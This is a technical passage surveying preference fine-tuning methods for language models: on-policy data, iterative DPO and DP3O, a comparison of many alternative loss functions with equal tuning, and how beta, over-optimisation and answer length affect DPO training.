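On-policy data consist of answers from the model being trained. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues made an early case for using them in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024). They group on-policy sampling with losses that lower the probability of rejected answers, and describe both as "mode-seeking", meaning they concentrate probability on a few good answers instead of spreading it across all plausible ones. The experiments by Tang, Swamy and their colleagues in the previous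 section also favoured on-policy data.

Later results favour on-policy data less clearly. The Olmo and delta learning datasets contain mostly other models' answers and still brought large gains. Such answers can also expose the model being trained to things it would rarely write itself. With on-policy data, the model has to produce both better and worse answers, and someone has to tell them apart.

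Comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data can mislead if the two also have different labellers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* avoids this by labelling both with PairRM, a small ranking model. The on-policy pairs are two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, sampled from the current policy, and the off-policy pairs are the original UltraFeedback pairs, relabelled.

### Repeated rounds

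On-policy answers go out of date as the policy changes, so iterative DPO collects new ones after each round. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Train a separate preference model on the existing comparisons. This is the same kind of model as RLHF's reward model.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
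3. Pair the answer that the preference model likes most with the one it likes least.
4. Run DPO on these pairs, then return to step 2 with new prompts.

Online DPO shortens each round to a single batch. In the version with AI feedback, a language model labels the answers. Swamy and colleagues' gains over offline training came from a version that used a reward model instead.

Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with eight answers per prompt and a third of the prompts in each round. A larger reward model supplied the true preferences. Each score averages the win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's preferred answers. Iterative DPO scored 41.2% after one round, 61.8% after two and 72.7% after three, while ordinary DPO scored 63.3% using all the data at once.

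They attribute much of this advantage to the separate preference model. When the policy's own implicit reward chose the pairs instead, three rounds reached only 66.8%. Taken at face value, these results suggest that repeated sampling accounts for 3.5 points of the improvement over ordinary DPO and the better labeller for the other 5.9. This fits the previous section's argument that judging is easier to learn than writing, but the experiment used a small model and only about 4,700 training prompts.

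A general-purpose AI judge may produce poor labels. A separate test used a 7-billion-parameter model's judgements as the correct answers. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model matched them 52.2% of the time when simply asked which answer was better, and 68.3% of the time after being trained as a judge. The separate preference model matched them 82.4% of the time.

### Wrong labels and DP3O

Zhang and colleagues also tested how readily DPO policies and preference models memorise labelling mistakes. They assigned training labels at random and trained one model of each kind on them from the same checkpoint. The policy learned the random labels almost perfectly and became worse at predicting real preferences, while the preference model could not fit the random labels.

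This motivates their method, DP3O, which uses the preference model to soften the labels instead of labelling new answers. If that model gives the recorded preference a probability p, DP3O trains the policy towards

q = α + (1 − α) · p

where α sets how far to trust the recorded label, and α = 1 gives ordinary DPO. The weight on each update changes from 1 − σ(margin) to q − σ(margin), so the policy stops widening the margin once its own prediction reaches q. With α = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the target is 0.85, which corresponds to a margin of 1.73. If the preference model doubts the label and gives it only 0.1, the target is 0.55 and the margin just 0.20.

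The table shows average win rates when Zhang and colleagues flipped some of the labels. The next section covers losses that handle label noise without a second model.

| Method | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |

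With clean labels, DP3O recovers only about half of iterative DPO's advantage, in 42% less time, though Zhang and colleagues call the two methods comparable. DP3O does better with noisy labels, because iterative DPO treats the preference model's predictions as certain and trains on that model's errors again in every round. At 45% noise, the iterative policy's win rate fell from round to round.

DP3O's gains were smaller for larger models trained on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the length-controlled win rate from DPO's 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama 3 8B. The MT-Bench scores did not change.

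## Choosing a loss function

Many losses besides DPO's can train a policy on preference pairs. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested 19 alternatives, most of which were introduced with experiments showing that they beat DPO. Some change only the function applied to the margin. Others accept single answers instead of pairs, drop the reference model or allow for wrong labels. When researchers tune every method equally, the losses that compare two answers usually score within a few points of one another, so the feedback available is a better guide to choosing a loss than published rankings.

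### One family of losses

Let h be the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, so that the margin is βh. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write the loss for a pair as

f(βh)

where f is a convex function, meaning that its slope never decreases, and slopes downwards at zero. Training starts at h = 0, so the downward slope ensures that the first update favours the preferred answer. Choosing f is the same problem as choosing a loss for a yes-or-no classifier, and three standard classifier losses correspond to three well-known methods. The table gives each loss and its slope with respect to h at β = 0.1.

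| Method | Loss | Loss at h = 2 | Slope at h = 2 | Loss at h = 40 | Slope at h = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−βh)) | 0.598 | −0.045 | 0.018 | −0.0018 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − βh) | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| IPO (squared) | (h − 1/(2β))² | 9 | −6 | 1,225 | +70 |

A negative slope means that an update widens the gap between the two answers. All three losses widen it at h = 2. At h = 40, DPO still widens the gap, but its slope is 25 times smaller. SLiC stops widening it at h = 10, where its loss reaches zero. IPO narrows the gap at h = 40 because h is above its target of 1/(2β) = 5. The slope sizes in different rows are not comparable, because each loss has its own scale.

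Papers also scale IPO differently, so a β copied from one can be wrong for another. The table follows *Cal-DPO* (2024). A survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), uses (βh − ½)², which has the same target but multiplies the loss by β². Tang and colleagues use (βh − 1)², whose target is 1/β. In this example, their β = 0.1 gives a target of 10, which corresponds to β = 0.05 in the table.

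The original SLiC also differs from the hinge loss above. As Liu and colleagues give it, the loss is

max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ · log π(y* | x)

This loss uses no reference model, and δ is a fixed margin. The last term is the ordinary supervised training loss on a good answer y*, weighted by λ.

The same β restrains the policy by different amounts under different losses. Near h = 0, DPO's loss is approximately 0.693 − βh/2 + (βh)²/8. This is a squared loss with its minimum at βh = 2, which at β = 0.1 means h = 20, four times IPO's target. DPO should therefore need a higher β than IPO to keep the policy equally close to the reference model.

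Tang and colleagues tested this on summaries, using six functions for f and an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. For each function, they tried a range of β values and two learning rates, and evaluated the policy every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. Under every loss, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, with peaks of about the same height at similar KL values. But the squared loss did best with β near 1, while most of the others did best near 10. If they had compared the losses at a single β, they would have seen differences that disappear with tuning.

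### When one answer always wins

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Their objection to DPO starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the probability p that an answer wins into a reward gap of log(p / (1 − p)). The gap is 4.6 when p is 99%, 6.9 when it is 99.9%, and infinite when one answer always wins.

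The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of the winning answer over the losing one by e^(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. If the gap is infinite, the losing answer's probability is zero regardless of β or the probability the reference model gave it, so the KL penalty has no effect on the pair.

People seldom agree unanimously, but preference datasets often make it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another, three independent judges will all choose it 51% of the time. Most preference datasets record only one judgement per pair, so in nearly every pair, one answer has won 100% of the recorded comparisons.

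The next table gives the value of h that minimises each loss, averaged over many judgements of a single pair considered in isolation. β is again 0.1.

| Share of judgements won | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 10 | 1 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 10 | 3 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 or more | 5 |

With IPO, the gap changes in proportion to the share of judgements and never exceeds 5. The gap with SLiC is also limited, but it is the same for a narrow majority as for a near-unanimous one.

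IPO's target comes from a change to the objective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues maximise

E[Ψ(p(y preferred to y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ from the source of the training answers, and Ψ is a non-decreasing function. If Ψ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the solution is the same as for RLHF and DPO. That function rewards a rise from 99% to 99.9% more than five times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p, which cannot exceed 1.

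For a recorded comparison, the resulting loss pulls h towards 1/β when the preferred answer comes first and towards 0 when the order is reversed. Averaging the two squared errors gives a single target of 1/(2β). If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and one is always preferred, IPO's optimal probability for the preferred answer is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, while DPO's is 1 in all three cases.

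In their simulations, the team recorded one comparison for each pair among three answers and trained for 18,000 steps. DPO converged on the overall winner for every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was high. The team suggests that RLHF suffers less from this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. The researchers did not test language models. In an ordinary DPO run, the updates weaken as the margin grows and training stops after a few passes through the data, so the policy never reaches the optimum, where the margin is infinite.

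A fixed target has a drawback too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that it can be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. In the earlier example, the preferred answer's log-probability started 20 below the rejected one's. At β = 0.1, a perfect IPO fit improves the difference from −20 to −15, which leaves the rejected answer about 3 million times more likely. Reversing the order would require a β below 0.025. IPO, like DPO, also controls only the ratio between the two answers, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, so both can still become less likely.

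### Single answers marked good or bad

Products often collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer, with nothing to compare it to. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on such labels. Its name comes from the psychologists behind prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) summarises the loss as a weight times one minus the value of the answer. Written out, it is

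- λ_good · (1 − σ(r − z)) for a good answer
- λ_bad · (1 − σ(z − r)) for a bad one

Here r is the answer's implicit reward, and z, the reference point, is β times an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Programs usually estimate z by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, which adds computation. The two λ weights can correct for an uneven mix of good and bad answers. If there are nine good answers for every bad one, setting λ_bad to nine times λ_good gives the two groups equal total weight.

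The size of a KTO update depends on σ(r − z) · (1 − σ(r − z)), which is 0.25 when r equals z but only 0.018 when r is 4 away from z in either direction. In DPO, by contrast, a pair with a margin of −4 has a weight of 0.98. Examples that the policy gets badly wrong therefore have little effect on KTO training, which is useful if their labels are mistaken but a drawback if they are merely difficult.

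Binary classifier optimisation uses the logistic loss instead:

- −log σ(r − δ) for a good answer
- −log σ(δ − r) for a bad one

where δ is the midpoint between the average implicit rewards of good and bad answers. The link to DPO is an inequality. For any δ, σ(r_w − δ) · σ(δ − r_l) is smaller than σ(r_w − r_l), so the sum of the two classifier losses is always larger than the DPO loss on the same two answers. Pushing the sum down therefore also pushes down a ceiling on the DPO loss, even though nobody compared the answers directly. With rewards of 1 and −1 and δ = 0, the classifier losses add up to 0.63, against 0.13 for DPO.

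The classifier total can be a loose upper bound on the DPO loss. If both rewards rise by 2 and δ stays at 0, the DPO loss remains 0.13 because the difference between the rewards is unchanged, but the classifier total more than doubles to 1.36. The midpoint δ removes a shift that all prompts share, but one δ cannot fit every prompt because some prompts have higher rewards for all their answers. The good and bad labels must also come from similar prompts. If users mostly rate programming answers bad and cooking answers good, the policy can lower its loss by learning the topic rather than the quality of the answers.

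### Losses without a reference model

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage:

−log π(y_w | x) − λ · log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l)), where odds(y) = p / (1 − p)

The odds of an answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The mean is used because the probability of a whole answer is so close to zero that dividing by 1 − p would have almost no effect. If p is 0.6 for the preferred answer and 0.5 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 1, and the preference term is −log σ(0.405) = 0.51 before it is multiplied by λ.

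ORPO is designed to avoid both a separate SFT stage and a reference model, but this lowers quality. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. The original ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. Running SFT first and then using only ORPO's preference term raised this to 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4% from the same starting model. Keeping the supervised term after SFT lowered the result to 13.4%.

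SimPO, or simple preference optimisation, replaces the log-ratios with average log-probabilities per token:

−log σ((β / |y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ)

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer and γ is a target margin. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens and a total log-probability of −100, and the rejected one has 100 tokens and −60. The totals favour the rejected answer, but the averages, −0.5 and −0.6, favour the preferred one. Without this averaging, a loss that used only the policy's probabilities would penalise long answers. SimPO is equivalent to using a reference model that considers every token equally likely, since such a model adds the same constant to both averages.

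SimPO's two settings, β and γ, are hard to choose. β is typically between 2 and 10, because average log-probabilities are much smaller than totals. The ratio γ/β is the difference in average log-probability at which the weight on a pair falls to one half. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B on pairs with small reward gaps at β = 2. The win rate was 3.2% at γ = 6, 46.9% at γ = 3 and 49.5% at γ = 1. On pairs with large gaps, at β = 10, the win rate stayed between 30% and 32% over the same range of γ.

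They attribute the contrast to the data, but β also changed. Raising γ from 1 to 6 increases γ/β from 0.5 to 3 at β = 2, but only from 0.1 to 0.6 at β = 10. At a ratio of 3, the preferred answer's tokens must be about 20 times as likely on average as the rejected one's before the weight drops to one half. Their own loss cancels β by dividing the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities by the absolute value of their sum. This leaves one setting, which they choose before training from the spread of the resulting values.

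Some recipes use length-normalised DPO, which averages log-probabilities over the tokens in each answer but keeps the reference model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, uses this loss with β = 5 for seven of its eight models. For two answers of 200 tokens each, this is equivalent to ordinary DPO with β = 5/200 = 0.025.

Dropping the reference model only reduces the memory needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model from 140 GB to 126 GB, by the first section's estimates. Computing the reference log-probabilities before training saves as much memory without changing the loss.

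### Allowing for wrong labels

Conservative DPO assumes that a share ε of the labels are wrong. With m for the margin, its loss is

−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) − ε · log σ(−m)

The weight on an update becomes (1 − ε) − σ(m), which is zero when the policy's predicted preference equals 1 − ε. At ε = 0.1, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.2, or h = 22 at β = 0.1. At h = 40 the weight is −0.08, so the loss narrows the gap, as IPO does. DP3O, from the previous section, works the same way but sets a separate target for each pair. Conservative DPO needs no second model, but it also limits the gap on correctly labelled pairs.

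Robust DPO corrects for the errors on average:

[−(1 − ε) · log σ(m) + ε · log σ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

If labels flip at random with probability ε, the average of this loss over the possible flips is exactly the DPO loss on the correct label. The effects of wrong labels cancel out only over many judgements. On any one pair, the weight never falls below ε / (1 − 2ε), or 0.125 at ε = 0.1, so the loss keeps widening the gap without limit. Since most pairs have a single label, this can make over-fitting worse. Both methods also need an estimate of ε, and both assume that errors are random, so neither can correct for the repeated mistakes of a judge that favours long answers.

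### Comparisons with equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of these losses. They started every method from the same SFT starting point, tried at least six values of β and four learning rates, and reported each method's best result. For ORPO and a similar method, ASFT, they removed the supervised term and added a β. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4o judging 500 summaries per method. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on Arena-Hard.

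| Loss | Type | Summaries, win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO, adapted | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT, adapted | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

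A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss, such as binary classifier optimisation, also depends on each score separately. On summaries the type of loss hardly mattered, and only ASFT was clearly behind. On Arena-Hard all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones, as predicted. If the type made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 70. Mistral 7B showed the same split. The pairwise losses differed from each other by at most 2.5 points, and each score had a margin of error of about 2 points.

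The proposed explanation is that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to raise or lower all the scores for a prompt, which does not change their order. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither type of loss works well, so the gap appears on tasks of intermediate difficulty. The results fit this explanation, but the evidence for the gap itself is stronger. The experiment did not include KTO or binary classifier optimisation, but both score answers one at a time, so the results are still a reason not to split existing pairs into single labels.

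Tuning β had a larger effect than most changes of loss function. Choosing the best β instead of leaving it at 1 raised the summary win rate by 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 points for ASFT.

Li covered more losses but did not tune them. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B five times with each of 20 losses, including DPO, on pairs that the model generated from GSM8K training problems. Models trained with DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems on average. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%. DPOP, which is designed to stop the preferred answer's probability from falling, scored 53.6%, IPO 52.4%, conservative DPO 50.7% and KTO 50.5%. After correction for 19 comparisons, no loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse.

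That result is weak evidence because DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs, so with five runs per loss the test could easily miss a real gain of 4 points. A seeding bug also made all five runs end with exactly the same training loss for 12 of the 20 methods, so those runs were not independent trials. SimPO's poor score may come from its settings, listed as β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which give γ/β = 5. That ratio is further into the range where Fan and colleagues saw SimPO fail.

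The ranking also changed with model size. Li trained a 7-billion-parameter model through small add-on layers, using the same β and γ, and SimPO came first:

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 7B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

Much of this may be due to formatting. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model solved 62.9% of the problems when the grader accepted an answer anywhere in the text, but only 10.7% when the grader required the expected format. The 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and a form of GRPO all scored within 0.6 points of one another on MATH, a harder test they had not been trained for.

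### Does the loss matter less than the model and the data?

Li concludes that the choice of loss changes scores by about 1 point and model size by about 50. The first figure does not fit the results above, where average scores for 20 losses ranged from 38% to 54% and four preference losses differed by up to 5.6 points at 7 billion parameters. The figure for model size comes only from GSM8K and is subject to its formatting problem.

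Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the base model's effect more fairly, because they tuned every loss at both model sizes and used the same data. In their results, the base model clearly mattered more than the loss. The best Arena-Hard score was 6.8% with the 3-billion-parameter Llama and 21.5% with the 8-billion one, a difference of 14.7 points. Changing the loss moved the larger model's score by at most 8 points, or 2.5 among pairwise losses.

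The evidence that the choice of dataset matters more than the choice of loss is indirect. Ivison and colleagues' average score after DPO varied by 9.5 points across 14 datasets, far more than the gap between tuned pairwise losses, but the two comparisons used different benchmarks. None of these experiments tests several losses on each of several datasets. A loss that does poorly on clean pairs could work better than others on a dataset with many wrong labels, or one that only has ratings of individual responses.

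With ordinary preference pairs, it therefore makes sense to improve the data first, then tune DPO's learning rate and β, and only then try another pairwise loss with the same tuning budget. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* found that good settings depend on the model, the dataset and the goal, so a β from another comparison is only a starting point. Datasets that record how much better one answer is than the other need different losses, which a later section covers.

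The memory column in the table lists the networks that training keeps loaded.

| Loss | Feedback needed | Memory | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs | Policy + reference | No limit on the gap when one answer always wins |
| IPO | Pairs | Policy + reference | Fixed target may not overturn the reference model's ranking; papers scale β differently |
| SLiC, hinge form | Pairs | Policy + reference | Same target for narrow and overwhelming preferences |
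| KTO | Single answers, good or bad | Policy + reference, with extra computation for z | Nearly ignores examples the policy gets badly wrong |
| Binary classifier optimisation | Single answers, good or bad | Policy + reference | Can learn differences between prompts instead of answers |
| ORPO | Pairs | Policy | One-stage training did much worse than SFT followed by a preference loss |
| SimPO | Pairs | Policy | Very sensitive to γ/β; nothing ties the policy to its starting point |
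| Conservative DPO | Pairs and an estimated error rate | Policy + reference | Also limits the gap on correctly labelled pairs |
| Robust DPO | Pairs and an estimated error rate | Policy + reference | No limit on the gap; the correction holds only on average |

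## Setting the training strength and detecting over-optimisation

Once the data and loss are chosen, how far DPO moves the policy from the reference model depends on β, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Training that is too weak changes the model little, while training that is too strong makes its answers worse. This often happens while the loss is still improving, so the loss curve is a poor guide to when to stop.

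### What each setting controls

β determines how far apart the two answers in a pair must move before the updates fade. As in the previous section, h is the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, and the margin is βh, so halving β doubles the h that a pair must reach. The learning rate scales the change in the parameters after each batch, and the number of passes determines how many batches there are. With a low learning rate or a short run, training can end long before the policy has moved as far as β would allow.

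Researchers have often set β to around 0.1. Park, Rafailov and colleagues compared 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues made a single pass over 92,000 pairs in batches of 128, or about 720 updates, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

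The effect of a learning rate depends on the optimiser. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, used 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 400 times higher, but trained only small add-on layers and used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. RMSProp, which Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used, divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so the scale of the loss matters much less. AdamW, a common choice for language models, does the same.

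### β also changes the size of each update

The slope of the DPO loss with respect to h is

−β · σ(−βh)

so β has two effects. Inside the logistic function, it determines when the weight on a pair fades. In front, it multiplies every update. At the start of training h is 0 and the slope is −β/2, or −0.05 at β = 0.1 and −0.0005 at β = 0.001. Kruzhilov confirmed this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Over a 20-fold range of β, the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2%.

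Lowering β should let the policy move further, but under SGD it also slows training down. In these runs, the final KL divergence per token was 0.54 at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002, but at still lower values the policy hardly moved. Kruzhilov explains this with a simple model in which training on a pair effectively stops once the size of the slope falls below a tolerance τ, which stands for noise and the limited length of the run. Solving β · σ(−βh) = τ for h gives

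h = (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1)

If β is below 2τ, the slope is too small from the start for training to have any effect. Above 2τ, the final h rises with β to a peak at β ≈ 4.6τ and then declines. The measurements suggested a τ of about 0.0006, which puts the peak near β = 0.003. By the formula, h is 59% of its peak value at β = 0.01 and 11% at β = 0.1.

The usual values of β lie well to the right of this peak, where raising β does keep the policy closer to the reference model. AdamW also hides most of the effect unless β is very small. At any β, however, monitoring the loss can miss large differences between policies, because the loss depends only on the product βh. A margin of 2, for example, requires h = 200 at β = 0.01 but only h = 100 at β = 0.02. Kruzhilov trained one model with each of these values on UltraFeedback, halving the learning rate for the second so that the first updates were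 the same size. The validation losses were almost identical, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 points. With the same procedure on another dataset, the KL differed tenfold.

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide the loss by β and subtract a constant:

(1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βh)) / 2)

This loss has the same minimum as the DPO loss, but its slope is −σ(−βh), which starts at −0.5 for any β. Multiplying the learning rate of an ordinary SGD run by β reproduces that run with the new loss. The new loss does not produce better models, and eight paired runs showed no significant difference in test scores. Its advantages are that β and the learning rate no longer interfere with each other and that loss curves can be compared across values of β.

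### Quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation in policies trained against a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for it in DPO, IPO and SLiC, which don't use one. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each combination of loss and model size. At four points during the pass through the training data and again at the end, GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

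Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. In the runs with the loosest constraints, the win rate peaked after about a quarter of the pass, then declined while KL kept rising. The smallest model reached higher KL than the others at the same settings and over-optimised almost immediately. IPO kept KL lower than DPO or SLiC did, and with the largest model its win rate showed little or no decline. That comparison is biased towards IPO, though, because the same β restrains the policy more under IPO than under DPO, as the previous section explained. Tests of DPO and SLiC with a Gemma 2 model and a dialogue dataset showed a similar rise and fall.

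The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. The slope, a − b · log d − b, is zero at the peak, d* = e^(a/b − 1), where R equals b · d*. Substituting d* back into the formula gives

R(d) = b · d · (1 − log(d / d*))

According to this formula, stopping below the best KL by a given factor lowers R less than overshooting it by the same factor. A run that stops at a quarter of the best KL has half the best d and still reaches 85% of the peak R. A run that continues to four times the best KL keeps only 61%, and at 7.4 times the best KL, R is back to zero.

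The evidence for the hump is stronger than the evidence for this formula. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. Each win rate is based on only 256 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 6 points, which is too large to locate the peak of a single run precisely.

Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate. DPO and SLiC showed almost no relationship. IPO showed a weak one, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. The relationship disappeared among IPO models of the same size.

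More recent models behave similarly. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes and then dropped. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was not the best one, and checkpoints with a higher loss often had better win rates. These models peaked much later than the loosely constrained Pythia runs, perhaps partly because Barla and colleagues trained only add-on layers. Because the peak varies this much, no fixed number of passes is safe for every setup.

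### Many policies have the same loss

In RLHF, over-optimisation comes from the reward model scoring new answers too highly. DPO's loss, by contrast, depends only on the answers in the dataset, and it can leave the probabilities of all other answers undetermined.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible answers. Suppose the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The dataset contains two labels that contradict each other: one person preferred answer 1 to answer 2, and another preferred answer 2 to answer 1. The total loss is

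−log σ(βh) − log σ(−βh), where h = log(π(1) / π(2))

The reference probabilities cancel because they are equal. The loss has its minimum of 1.386 at h = 0, when answers 1 and 2 are equally likely. Policies with probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) both satisfy this condition, and shrinking the first two values further together leads towards (0, 0, 1). The DPO loss is therefore the same whether the policy writes only answers that people have judged or almost always writes the one that nobody has judged.

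Song and colleagues' example of missing coverage, in the section on DPO and reward models, had a similar tie, but its reference model never wrote the third answer. Here the reference model writes that answer a third of the time, and the tie exists because the dataset happens to omit it. Any real dataset has such gaps. Each comparison constrains one difference between two log-ratios, so 92,000 comparisons impose at most 92,000 constraints, far fewer than the number of possible answers. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, any probability that the answers in the dataset lose must go to answers outside it.

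A small experiment showed this happening during training. The researchers trained a recurrent network to choose paths through a decision tree, first by imitating three example paths and then with a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data. Repeated DPO runs distributed this probability differently, as expected if many solutions fit equally well. Training on one preference is an extreme case, and training a large language model does not select at random among policies with equal loss, because the model's starting point and shared parameters favour some over others. The argument shows that a low loss can't rule out a bad policy, but it doesn't show how often training produces one.

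The token-level interpretation of DPO suggests why a low β makes the problem worse. The value of a partial answer lies between the average and the highest value of its possible continuations, and a low β moves it towards the highest. Most of these continuations are not in the data, and a single one that the model overrates can then have a large effect on the partial answer's value.

### Growing response length

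DPO can move a policy outside its training data, and answer length is a well-documented example. Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets in which people slightly favoured longer answers. In a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, while in a dataset of Reddit summaries the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of β produced longer answers.

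The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own answers, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on answers written by the trained policy. Park and colleagues conclude that the length bias appears outside the training data, which fits the argument about undetermined probabilities. However, some of the correlation would arise even if the policy had no preference for length. On text the policy writes itself, the average log-ratio per token is a KL divergence and therefore positive, so longer answers tend to have a higher total log-ratio.

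To discourage long answers, they subtract α points of reward for each token. Repeating the DPO derivation with r − α|y| in place of r gives the loss

−log σ(βh + α · (|y_w| − |y_l|))

where |y| is the number of tokens. At α = 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5, and a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter starts with 0.62. Training therefore learns more from the pairs in which the better answer is also the shorter one.

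In a dialogue run with two passes over the data, ordinary DPO reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of the first pass, when its answers were already nearly twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only length and KL increased. With the length term, the win rate rose throughout training and finished higher than ordinary DPO's, with less than 40% of the KL and answers about half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that GPT-4, the judge, caused the early peak because it tends to favour long answers.

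Controlling length does not prevent over-optimisation in general. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues added the same term to their summarisation runs, the win rate still rose and then fell, and the decline may have been worse. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the likelihood counts extra tokens, which made answers 10–40% shorter and improved performance.

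Evaluations also need to correct for length. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) reports AlpacaEval 2 results with and without this correction. Sun's method penalises the reference model's most likely answer whenever the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one.

| Model and method | Length relative to DPO | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
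|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 100% | 39.5% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 92% | 37.7% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Sun's method | 108% | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, DPO | 100% | 70.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, SimPO | 92% | 66.1% | 73.1% |
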